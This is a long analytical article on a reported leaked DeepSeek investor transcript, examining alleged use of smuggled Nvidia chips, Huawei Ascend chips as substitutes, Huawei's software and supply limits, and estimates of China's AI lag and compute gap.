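American officials had reasons other than the transcript to suspect DeepSeek. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, which concluded that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of chips that were then restricted from export to China. Those restrictions covered the H20, which had come under a licence requirement only that month, and the H800, which had been legal to sell to China for most of 2023. A large stock of restricted chips could therefore consist mainly of lawful purchases. The H100s in SemiAnalysis's estimate would be harder to explain, since Nvidia had never been free to sell that model to China in volume.

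The committee also asked Nvidia for details of its sales in China and Southeast Asia. Nvidia answered that it followed the government's directions on what it could sell and where. It said its large revenue from Singapore reflected customers' billing addresses, and the products went elsewhere, including to the United States and Taiwan, but not to China.

A senior State Department official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had access to large volumes of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around export controls. Nvidia replied that its review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s.

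That matches what DeepSeek has published. Besides reporting 2,048 H800s for V3, it said in a September 2025 Nature paper that it trained R1 on 512 H800s. These disclosures describe particular training runs and could be accurate without covering all of DeepSeek's chips, so they don't refute the official's allegation.

In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips. The smugglers had supposedly installed the chips in data centers outside China, where inspectors could check them, then dismantled the servers and shipped the parts into China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such "phantom" data centers and that the story seemed farfetched, but that it pursued any tip it received.

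In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, which were probably in a data center in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. If the official was right, Liang's remark in May understated what DeepSeek was already doing. But the two accounts only weakly corroborate each other, because neither includes a document, a serial number or a quantity, and Liang never said he was talking about Blackwell.

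The smuggling trade was large enough to supply DeepSeek. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. More evidence came after the leak. Ferreira (2026), in *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, described an investigation into how Chinese companies got around the rules. In November researchers found what Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) called fingerprints of Blackwell chips in models from China. Such traces may reveal which hardware a developer used, but the developer could have rented it abroad.

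### Huang's testimony and the remote-access rule

In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting the company's AI chips. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as the first time Huang had acknowledged that smugglers were getting Nvidia's advanced chips into China.

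Huang said that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was working to strengthen its safeguards. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) quotes him blaming a "very complicated" supply chain. This defense is at least coherent, because Nvidia sells many of its processors to companies that build them into servers and then resell them, so a machine can pass through several owners before it reaches China. Senators from both parties asked how much Huang had known about this, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). They also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore.

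His admission makes it more plausible that a Chinese company could find noncompliant cards in 2026, but it isn't evidence that DeepSeek did. It also slightly weakens Nvidia's earlier dismissals, because Nvidia had cited the lack of proof as a reason to doubt reports of large-scale diversion.

Besides smuggling, the committee was concerned about remote access to chips. Its chairman, Tim Scott, said in his opening statement that Chinese developers were reportedly using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). For years this had been a largely legal alternative to importing the chips, because the controls covered shipping chips but not renting time on them abroad.

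A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrowed that gap. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centers that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The requirement applies to supplying the chips, so a foreign data center operator may have to choose between getting Nvidia's newest hardware and keeping its large Chinese customers.

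If Liang was right that DeepSeek had built all its own clusters, the rule would affect it less than companies that rely on rented chips. He did not say where the clusters were. The word "noncompliant" also doesn't fit rented chips very well, because he spoke of buying cards and because renting them abroad was mostly lawful in May.

### The legal questions

If Liang did mean chips that the United States had barred, investigators would first need to find out whether anybody shipped them without a licence. The exporter or reseller would be the obvious suspect, but the buyer could also be liable. American export law still applies to a controlled product after it leaves the country, and it prohibits people from buying or using one when they know that a violation has occurred. DeepSeek's liability could therefore depend on what it knew about its suppliers. A Chinese company that bought old H800s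 from another Chinese company might have broken no American rule, depending on how the seller had acquired them and on the terms of the original sale.

The prohibition also covers financing such a purchase. Liang was speaking to investors whose money would go largely into chips, so a prosecutor could in principle ask what they understood him to mean, but one imprecise sentence would be weak evidence that they knew of a violation.

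Smuggled processors might have entered China without a customs declaration or the proper tax, which would violate Chinese law regardless of US policy. A company can disregard Beijing's advice to buy Chinese chips without committing an offense, though it may face other consequences.

The transcript does not prove that DeepSeek bought any noncompliant cards, and a court would first want the recording, or a witness, to show that Liang said the words. Purchase records and the serial numbers of the machines that arrived in the spring of 2026 would be far more useful, because investigators could use them to trace each server back to the customer that Nvidia or its partners originally sold it to.

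## Whether Huawei's chips can replace Nvidia's

Liang reportedly told the investors that Huawei's newest AI system could completely replace Nvidia's GB200 and GB300. He also said that almost every machine DeepSeek was about to receive came from Nvidia. Both statements can be true, because "replace" can refer to performance, price, programmability, or supply.

| Question | Liang's reported answer |
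|---|---|
| Can Huawei's system do the same work? | Yes, with four Huawei cards for each Nvidia card, and two years later |
| Is the price acceptable? | Yes, even at three times Nvidia's price |
| Can engineers use it? | Many doubt it, but DeepSeek will prove them wrong within a year |
| Can DeepSeek buy enough? | No, and probably not before 2029 |

People can accurately quote Liang on either side of this question. His remarks about performance and price support the case that Huawei can replace Nvidia, but his remarks about supply, from the same part of the talk, support the case that DeepSeek cannot do without Nvidia.

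Liang also said Chinese chips would have a hard time replacing Nvidia's in a normal market, where he could buy Nvidia's cards. They have an opening because buyers have no choice. He was therefore describing Huawei's system as an adequate substitute, not necessarily the one he would pick. 快科技's *DeepSeek梁文锋：英伟达CUDA正自掘坟墓 华为可完全平替英伟达* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, has the replacement claim in its headline but also quotes his remarks about a normal market and the shortage.

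### Four cards for one

A Huawei supernode links many Ascend chips so that they work as one machine. Liang said the 950 supernode could do everything Nvidia's GB300 system can, with the same response times. He was speaking in May, before the 950 supernode was on the market, and expected Huawei to ship it in the third or fourth quarter of 2026.

Liang treated four Huawei cards as equivalent to one Nvidia GB300. A GB300 module contains two AI processors, but he was probably counting single processors, as he did when he equated 16,000 Huawei cards with 4,000 Nvidia B-series processors.

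The rate depends partly on which Ascend 950 he meant. Huawei's roadmap includes the 950PR and the 950DT, which have the same processor but different memory, according to the research group Epoch AI. The 950PR has slower memory and is best at processing the user's text. The 950DT, due in the fourth quarter of 2026, has faster memory, which matters more for generating the answer. The table uses Epoch's figures to compare four of each with one B300, the processor in a GB300. A petaflop is a thousand teraflops.

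| | Four 950PRs | Four 950DTs | One B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit arithmetic (petaflops) | 8 | 8 | 13.5 |
| Memory speed (terabytes a second) | 6.4 | 16 | 8 |
| Approximate price | no estimate | $80,000 | $40,000 |

It would take almost seven Ascend 950DTs to match a B300 in 4-bit arithmetic, which AI companies use mainly to run finished models. Training mostly uses longer number formats, in which the difference is smaller. The 950DT does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, while a B200 does about 2.3 times as much as an H100, so it takes between four and five 950DTs to match a B200. In memory speed, two 950DTs match a B300. Four to one is therefore a reasonable round number for training, though it understates Nvidia's advantage in some other work.

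Linking the cards is a separate problem. Nvidia connects 72 processors in a rack, and each can communicate with any other at full speed. Huawei plans to connect up to 8,192 chips in layers: 64 to a rack, 16 racks to a group, and eight groups to a supernode. Neighboring chips have fast, direct connections, but messages between distant chips pass through shared links that can become congested. Huawei advertises that each chip can send one terabyte a second into the network, but the data may arrive more slowly. Epoch points out that Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge this, so outsiders cannot check Liang's claim that response times are the same.

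DeepSeek's models may suit the design fairly well. Each token is handled by small parts of the network called experts, and spreading these across more chips leaves each chip with less to store and compute. The messages between chips are small, so the lower bandwidth of Huawei's links matters less. The software still has to keep most traffic between nearby chips.

Liang's two-year lag is shorter than Epoch's estimate of three to four years, but Epoch compared single chips, while Liang allowed Huawei four cards for each Nvidia card. He measured from the GB200's arrival in 2024 to the supernode's in late 2026. Epoch expects Huawei to first come close to the B200 with the Ascend 970 in late 2028, four years after the B200. Liang's four-to-one ratio will also go out of date quickly, since Epoch estimates that Nvidia's best chip in 2027 will do about 17.5 times as much arithmetic as Huawei's.

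### What a Huawei system costs

Liang said Huawei's system would cost more than Nvidia's, perhaps by 50% or 100%, and that even 200% would not matter. He seems to have meant the price of a system that does the same work, not the price of each card. Epoch's figures support that interpretation, because four 950DTs at $20,000 each cost twice as much as a B300. But Epoch assumed the $20,000 price because no authoritative one was available.

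Liang expected Huawei's cards to become obsolete sooner than Nvidia's, so the difference in yearly cost is larger than the difference in purchase price. He would write off an Nvidia card over five years and a Huawei card over three at most. If the two systems cost the same to buy, the yearly write-off would be 20% of the price for Nvidia's and at least 33.3% for Huawei's. Huawei's would then cost at least two thirds more per year, and a higher purchase price would increase that difference.

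| Price of a Huawei system doing the same work | Yearly cost compared with Nvidia's | Months to recover the price |
|---|---|---|
| Same as Nvidia's | 1.67 times | 10 |
| 50% higher | 2.5 times | 15 |
| 100% higher | 3.33 times | 20 |
| 200% higher | 5 times | 30 |

The last column shows why Liang could be relaxed about the price. It starts from his ten-month pricing rule and assumes that a Huawei system would bring in as much as the Nvidia system it replaced. Even at three times the price, the Huawei system would pay for itself in 30 months, just within its three-year life. But DeepSeek would have only six months of income left to cover running costs and make a profit, compared with 50 months on an Nvidia system. The calculation applies only to systems that serve customers. Training systems earn nothing directly, so the higher price reduces how much training DeepSeek can afford.

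Electricity probably adds little to the cost. A B300 draws up to about 1.4 kilowatts. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, running it all year would cost about $1,200, while writing off its $40,000 price over five years costs $8,000 a year. If four 950DTs used twice as much power as one B300, they would add another $1,200 a year to the electricity bill, but they would add about $18,700 a year to the write-off, bringing it to about $26,700.

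Liang nevertheless gave electricity as his reason for the short write-off. He said the 950 was good in 2026 and would be acceptable in 2027, but would use too much power after that. On these numbers, the electricity bill alone would hardly justify scrapping a working card. His reason makes more sense if a data center's power supply is limited, because old chips then use power that newer ones could use more efficiently. Nvidia claims that its Rubin generation does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell. Digital Citizen adds that using four times as many chips can require more cooling, floor space and networking equipment.

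### CUDA and TileLang

Liang said Nvidia's software advantage was disappearing quickly. He expected DeepSeek to show within a year, by about May 2027, that Chinese chips had no software problem at all. 快科技 dropped the words "within the next year" from the start of the quotation, which makes his forecast read as a claim that the problem has already gone.

One of his reasons was that AI can write code, which makes it much easier to build an equivalent of everything Nvidia offers. *ForgeTrain* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It describes training programs that AI developed for both Nvidia's H100 and Huawei's Ascend chips, though the Ascend programs trained models of only 130 million and 1 billion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

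AI is also better at writing code for Nvidia's chips than for Huawei's. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a paper by a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute on training DeepSeek's models with Ascend chips, explains that language models have learned from a large body of public CUDA code, while Huawei's chips have an unusual design and their own programming language, AscendC. An AscendC program has one part that runs on the chip and another that schedules the work, and the AI has to keep them consistent. The team did get an AI agent to speed up such programs by starting with working code, then repeatedly changing it, checking the results and measuring the speed. This suggests AI can reduce the work of leaving CUDA, but Nvidia's engineers can use AI too.

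In May, Liang told an investor that DeepSeek had a project to write TileLang code with AI, but that people had written all of its TileLang code so far.

His other main reason for optimism was TileLang, a language for writing kernels. AI models rely on these small programs, each of which performs one operation on a chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. The programmer describes how to divide the data into blocks and what to do with each block, and a compiler translates that into instructions for a particular chip. Engineers can therefore rewrite CUDA kernels with much less code and, in principle, reuse most of the work on another maker's hardware. Liang described TileLang as DeepSeek's own technology, but iFeng Tech adds in brackets that a Peking University team developed it.

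An investor asked whether this would make the programs slower. Liang first said it greatly improved efficiency, apparently meaning the engineers' efficiency. When the investor asked specifically about the hardware, Liang said a loss of 1% to 2% would be acceptable.

Keeping the loss that small requires a very good compiler for each chip. The Shenzhen team found that kernels written in Triton, a similar high-level language, gave correct results on Ascend chips but did not make full use of the chips' fast internal memory. It rewrote them in AscendC. A portable program can therefore run correctly on a new chip and still run slowly, though TileLang may not have the same weakness as Triton. Liang seemed aware of this risk. He said that DeepSeek's main job in working with Huawei was to get the TileLang compiler right, and that it had not finished.

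Liang also expected both Nvidia and Huawei to design chips solely for AI use, now that AI chips outsell gaming cards, and he thought such chips would have no particular tie to CUDA. Nvidia started out making gaming cards, and CUDA works on both those and its AI chips. Liang thought supporting both made sense when gaming was the larger market.

This is the weakest of the three. Nvidia can separate its AI chips from its gaming cards and still have them run CUDA, which its customers will want because they already have CUDA code. Epoch attributes much of the software advantage to Nvidia's work with leading AI companies, which push the chips to their limits and expose problems that Nvidia then fixes. That work has little to do with gaming. Specialization can also make a chip harder to program. The Shenzhen team found that ordinary matrix multiplication ran close to capacity on Huawei's chips,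 but the more irregular steps of DeepSeek's attention mechanism, which selects the earlier parts of a text that matter for each token, left the arithmetic units mostly idle.

Epoch's account suggests a better argument for Liang's forecast. Chinese AI companies are short of chips and have a strong incentive to get the most out of Huawei's, so they could find and help fix the faults in Huawei's software, as Nvidia's customers did with CUDA. DeepSeek is a particularly useful partner because it publishes much of its work. Epoch thinks this process is real but at an early stage, and estimates that Huawei's software is still years behind Nvidia's.

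### Huawei's allocation and output

Liang described supply as the one real problem with Chinese AI chips. Huawei was giving DeepSeek 16,000 cards, enough to fill roughly two supernodes. He said training a model as large as the biggest American ones would take 50,000 Nvidia GB300s or 200,000 Huawei Ascend 950s, so DeepSeek's allocation was 8% of the Huawei cards it would need. He said the cards could train a model of DeepSeek's current generation but not the next one.

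The allocation was quite large for DeepSeek, although Liang played it down. By his exchange rate, it equals 4,000 B200s, which do as much arithmetic as about 9,200 H100s. If his H-equivalents were H100s, the Huawei cards would increase DeepSeek's May fleet by almost half. They look small mainly compared with a frontier training run or the very large number of Nvidia cards he hoped to buy.

Huawei could not easily offer many more chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, which agrees with the company's own expectation as reported by the Wall Street Journal.

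| Chip | Estimated 2026 output | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower type, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C (the older model) | 430,000 | foreign, from stockpiles and smuggling |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 240,000 with Chinese memory, 80,000 with smuggled |

DeepSeek's 16,000 cards would be about 1.5% of Huawei's 950s for the year. A run on 200,000 cards would need almost a fifth of the 950s, or more than 60% of the 950DTs. Every other Chinese AI company wants those chips too.

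Memory is the main constraint. Powerful AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. Chinese companies stockpiled millions of foreign stacks before the United States restricted exports to China in December 2024, but Epoch expects that supply to run out in 2026. China's own production is only beginning to grow. The shortage also explains why Huawei's 950PR uses a slower but more readily available kind of memory.

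Huawei makes fewer chips than Nvidia, and its chips are less powerful. Epoch estimates that Huawei's total 2026 output will be equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. These figures compare theoretical computing performance and leave out software, which would probably make Huawei's share of useful computing even smaller.

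Liang expected capacity to remain a problem from 2026 to 2028, but doubted that it would still be one in five years. He may be right if he meant that DeepSeek could eventually buy enough Huawei chips for a given model. In Epoch's optimistic scenario, Huawei would produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, at least 13 times its 2026 output. A training run on 200,000 Ascend 950s, roughly equivalent to 100,000 H100s, would then use less than 1% of a year's production. But Huawei's output would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, and by 2030 the largest American models may need far more computing power than such a run would provide.

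### Training DeepSeek's models on Ascend chips

According to Epoch, DeepSeek tried early on to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips.

DeepSeek most likely also used Nvidia chips for V4's original training, as the American official who spoke of Blackwells alleged. Huawei's 950PR did not enter mass production until the first quarter of 2026, which was late for a model released in April, although DeepSeek could have used older Ascends. In May, Liang said DeepSeek still had to repeat its training process on Huawei's cards, which also suggests that the original training used Nvidia's.

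Liang may have told the investors directly that DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia's cards. In the transcript, he says DeepSeek trained "V3" on those cards using TileLang instead of Nvidia's software. But TileLang's developers made it public only in January 2025, the month after V3's release. DeepSeek could have had it early, or the version number may be wrong and Liang may have said V4.

*SLAI T-Rex*, published in July 2026, is the best public evidence that Ascend chips can train a model of this kind. The Shenzhen team further trained the finished V4-Pro on operations research problems, such as scheduling and transport planning. It adjusted all 1.6 trillion parameters, which is much harder than adjusting a small part of the model.

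The team reported a utilization of 34.22%, the share of the chips' theoretical arithmetic speed that goes into calculations the model needs. The chips lose the rest while waiting for data or for each other, or doing other work. The openly available method the team started from achieved only 11.67%, so the team's changes made training nearly three times as fast.

Most of the difficulty came from moving data. Each processor had only 64 gigabytes of memory, so the team had to divide the model among many of them, and communication took up 52% of the processors' running time in the training step it analyzed. Sending tokens to the right experts accounted for only about a seventh of that communication time, which supports the idea that Huawei's fast connections suit DeepSeek's design. The team got the improvement by dividing the model differently, moving some data to ordinary computer memory when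 the chips did not need it, and combining or rewriting slow kernels.

A utilization of 34% is respectable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% for the original training of Beam, another AI model, on Nvidia B300s. But utilization is measured against each chip's own top speed, and slower chips are easier to keep busy. At 21%, a B300 does about 470 teraflops of useful work. If the Shenzhen team measured against the 910C's 16-bit speed of roughly 750 teraflops, each of its chips did about 257. The models and the kinds of training also differed, so this is only a rough comparison.

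The result supports Liang's view that engineers can make Huawei's chips work, but it is weak evidence about the 950 supernode because the team used the older 910C, in Huawei's 384-chip system. The team also started from a model that DeepSeek had already trained, and used only about 10,000 examples in the final stage of its own training. Training a model from scratch involves trillions of tokens and is a much harder test of reliability. The large improvement can also count against Liang, since it shows how poorly the standard software worked until specialists spent time on it.

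### Running them

The evidence is stronger for running finished models. *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, 2026) reported in December that, according to DeepSeek, Huawei's newest chips, the Ascend 950, were already handling substantial live customer traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model. That was about seven months after the investor meeting, well within Liang's year.

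Switching to a new chip is easier for running a model than for training it. The parameters stay fixed, and a company can divide its customers among many groups of chips, so a fault in one group doesn't have to stop the others. Flash is also the smaller of the V4 models, and "substantial" could mean a tenth of the traffic or most of it. DeepSeek has a reason to present the work favorably, because it wants other companies to adopt the same software. But it released the code, so anyone with Ascend 950s can measure how fast it runs and compare the cost with Nvidia's.

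## How far China trails the United States, and why

Moving its models to Huawei's chips would not be enough for DeepSeek to catch up with its American rivals. Liang reportedly told the investors that China was one to two years behind, used a twentieth of America's compute, and built models with roughly a tenth as many activated parameters. He treated the three gaps as one problem, but they can change independently. A company that learns to do more with each chip can shorten its lag in years while falling further behind in compute, and a new small model often beats a large one from the year before.

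### Liang's estimates of the lag

Liang's estimate of the time gap changed as he spoke. In the transcript, he says China is 12 months behind, then 12 to 18, then 6 to 12, then simply two years, and one sentence later, one to two years. He probably wanted the investors to remember the last estimate, because he used it to emphasize efficiency, saying that China arrives a year or two late but needs only a twentieth of the compute.

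Liang hoped to cut the lag to six months, or even three, while using "a fraction" of American compute. The Chinese phrase (*ji fen zhi yi*) normally means between a third and a ninth, so his target was based on DeepSeek having much more compute relative to its rivals than it had in May. Even then, he expected to overtake them only in a few chosen areas. He thought doing so everywhere was unrealistic while they had at least ten times the compute.

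Elsewhere in the talk he was more hopeful. He said that within the current approach to AI, China could roughly match foreign companies in one or two years and might have an adequate substitute for their models in 2026.

The size of the gap depends heavily on which American model Liang had in mind. He expected a DeepSeek model with 50 billion activated parameters to come close to what the transcript calls "open source", probably another mishearing of Anthropic's Opus. He thought a model of that size could not match the same company's larger, unreleased model, presumably Mythos. Matching that one might take 150 billion activated parameters, and DeepSeek could start training such a model no earlier than the end of 2026.

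### Measurements of the lag

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published the most detailed test of a DeepSeek model on 1 May 2026, less than three weeks before the meeting. It found that V4-Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models and roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4-Pro looked only about two months behind.

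CAISI used a statistical method that gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the model's chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ−δ)). A model therefore has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimated the abilities from all the results together, gave five subject areas equal weight, and compared the models by release date.

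The size of the gap varied greatly from test to test. GPT-5.5 was the strongest American model in the comparison.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025, a mathematics contest | 99% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond, advanced science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, repairing software | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles (semi-private set) | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench, rewriting programs in another language (not public) | 78% | 44% |
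| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

CAISI belongs to the government that restricts China's access to chips, so it has an interest in the answer. But it committed to its list of tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond, which makes a faulty setup less likely. Outsiders cannot repeat PortBench because CAISI has not published it.

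Other researchers compared open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. This is a reasonable substitute for comparing China with the United States, because the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones are American. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from the evaluation group METR on the longest tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs. *How far behind are open models?* separates public benchmarks from private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved.

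| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
| V4-Pro, benchmarks DeepSeek chose | about 2 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Best open-weight models, combined index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Open-weight models, length of tasks, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Open-weight models, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, December 2026 | 177 days |
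| V4-Pro, US government tests, May 2026 | about 8 months |
| Open-weight models, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

### Why the measurements disagree

Much of the disagreement is about which tests to use. Developers can train models on public benchmark questions, deliberately or because the questions end up in the training text, so the scores tend to overstate the abilities of models from a company that is trying to look close to the leader. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, adds that closed models tend to be more reliable and useful than open ones with similar scores.

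Old benchmarks also fail to show progress among the best models. Two models that both score 97% on a mathematics contest may differ a lot on harder problems. SemiAnalysis therefore compares models using different tests for each period. On its first set, Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9 against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and open models did not close that gap until July 2024. By then OpenAI had moved on to GPT-4o, which DeepSeek's V3 roughly matched that December, scoring 94.1 against 95.5. Anyone still using the first set would have concluded that open models had caught up.

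Estimates of the lag also depend on which models are measured. CAISI measured DeepSeek, while Raschka measured the leading open-weight model in December, which was Moonshot's. The estimates can also depend on which date counts as the release. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October but published its weights on 4 November, a difference of 12 days on a lag of about three months.

Unreleased models are a bigger problem for these comparisons, which all count from a model's release. An American company may use a finished model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it, so the real lag behind the best American models is probably longer than the table shows. Chinese companies could also be holding back models, but Liang said DeepSeek gives away the same models it runs for customers and likes to release a new version every two or three months.

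The best single estimate of DeepSeek's lag behind the United States in May 2026 is eight months, because it comes from broad tests of the company's own model at that time. This is within Liang's range of 6 to 12 months. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives a historical range of 6 to 18 months. A lag of two years is hard to defend for released models. Liang also gave that figure for Huawei's chips, so he may have had it in mind.

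By December, Moonshot had reached Liang's goal of a three-month gap, at least on Raschka's measure. DeepSeek's gap on the same measure could be quite different.

### The compute gap

If DeepSeek's 20,000 H-equivalents were a twentieth of an American rival's compute, the rival had 400,000. That seems low for a leading American company in 2026. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a study for Epoch AI, estimate that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents and that SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as many, which would be about 1.1 million. That is nearly three times the figure Liang implied and 57 times DeepSeek's fleet in May, although Colossus 2 may have grown between May and November.

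Liang may have meant the compute for one model rather than a whole company. Training a model with 50 billion activated parameters takes a sixteenth as much computation as training one with 800 billion on the same amount of text. That is close to his figure of a twentieth, and this reading fits his wording, since he spoke of getting "this thing" done with that share of the compute. His ratio is also close to that of Huawei's output to Nvidia's, which Epoch estimates at just under 4%.

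Horinger is a useful comparison because it is one of China's largest AI data centers. Cottier and Bye found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images to estimate how much heat, and therefore how much computing equipment, each building could handle. The four buildings with dense cooling totaled 286 megawatts. They inferred from Huawei's sales that the chips inside were probably mostly Ascend 910Cs. They left out one building that was not yet running.

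The method leaves a lot of uncertainty. Their 90% range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so Colossus 2 could have 8 to 31 times as much compute, even if the estimate for Colossus 2 is exact. Liang's factor of 20 falls within that range, but he was comparing something else.

Chinese companies also use chips outside China. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post forecast that these companies would have remote access to the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The first figure is about 12 times Horinger. Comparing data centers by country therefore overstates the gap between companies. But the forecast came out in October, before the American rule on remote access took effect.

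### The size of the largest models

Liang said the largest model in the world had about 800 billion activated parameters, while China's largest had tens of billions. He gave no source for the 800 billion figure, and the leading American companies do not publish their models' parameter counts, so it could be a well-informed guess or industry gossip.

His figure of 50,000 GB300s for the training run is at least consistent with it. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations for each activated parameter and each token of text. The Beam team reported that Nvidia's B300 does useful work at about 470 teraflops per processor. At that rate, 50,000 of them would do 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, enough to train a model with 800 billion activated parameters on 38 trillion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, so 38 trillion is plausible for a much larger model two years later.

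By Cottier and Bye's conversion rate, 50,000 of these processors equal 125,000 H100s, which is six times DeepSeek's fleet in May and about one and a half times everything running at Horinger.

A 16-fold difference in model size can mean a much larger difference in the computation needed for training. DeepMind researchers recommended in 2022 that developers increase the amount of training text in proportion to model size. Under that rule, going from 50 billion to 800 billion parameters would require 16 times the text, and so 256 times the computation. The actual difference is probably smaller, because companies already train small models on more text than the rule suggests.

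### What 50 billion yuan would buy

Liang also said that DeepSeek could not afford to train one of the largest models even if it spent all 50 billion yuan. 李 and 温 print this remark just before his estimate of 50,000 GB300s. Taken literally, the two statements imply that a GB300 costs more than 1 million yuan (about $147,000), well above the available prices.

| Basis | Yuan per processor | Cost of 50,000 (billion yuan) |
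|---|---|---|
| Implied by Liang's two remarks | more than 1,000,000 | more than 50 |
| Smuggled B200, with its share of a server, 2025 | about 400,000 | 20 |
| B300 at Epoch's $40,000 | 272,000 | 13.6 |
| B300 for 90 days, at a cloud company's hourly cost | 33,000 | 1.7 |

The price for smuggled chips comes from a July 2025 Financial Times report, which found resellers in China asking 3 to 3.5 million yuan for a rack of eight B200s. The hourly cost of $2.26 is what a cloud company pays to own and run the chip, according to SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 · 每美元性能*. At that rate, a three-month training run would use about 3% of DeepSeek's new funding.

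Liang was probably counting single processors. If he was counting GB300 modules, which have two processors each, the numbers would be closer. The chips would cost 27 billion yuan at Epoch's price, and networks, power equipment and buildings could bring the total to around 50 billion.

More likely, he was talking about everything it takes to develop and sell such a model. He said the 50,000 covered training alone, without research. Later he conceded that DeepSeek could train a model that large if it insisted, but couldn't do enough research first. This makes sense because a company that skips the experiments may use most of its chips for three months on a bad design. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, with only a small part going to the final training of the models it released.

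Buying the chips would also take time. Liang hoped to spend up to 20 billion yuan in 2026, and at that rate, spending 50 billion would take two and a half years.

Liang said that even if DeepSeek could build such a model, it could not afford to run it. CAISI lists V4-Pro at $3.48 per million output tokens. A model with 16 times as many activated parameters would need about 16 times as much arithmetic per token, so DeepSeek would have to charge roughly $56 per million to keep the same profit margin. Few of the customers who came to DeepSeek for its prices would pay that.

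So Liang did not plan to compete at that size for now. He wanted to get the most out of models with tens of billions of activated parameters, then move to 150 or 250 billion when DeepSeek had more chips. ChinaTalk concludes that he expects America to keep its lead in capability for now while China makes AI cheap.

### Liang's case for compute as the cause

"Compute" was also the one-word answer that Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026) took from the talk. Liang's argument goes roughly like this:

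1. American and Chinese companies hire from the same pool of talent, much of it Chinese. Of the very brightest people, slightly more than half go abroad and slightly fewer than half stay, more or less at random.
2. Researchers improve by running experiments. Chinese companies have fewer chips, so their researchers run fewer experiments and learn less.
3. Larger models are better, and DeepSeek chooses the size of its models according to the compute it has. It is still far from the point where making them larger would stop helping.
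4. The visible differences in people, models and uses therefore all come down to compute.

Liang said China is short of compute because it cannot buy enough chips and its companies invest less capital. He said even American salaries of $100 million are small compared with the cost of compute.

In 界面新闻's selection of his remarks, Liang says that the difference in people is small and then that Chinese talent is weaker overall. The second step explains this apparent contradiction. He seems to mean that people in China start with the same ability but get less practice.

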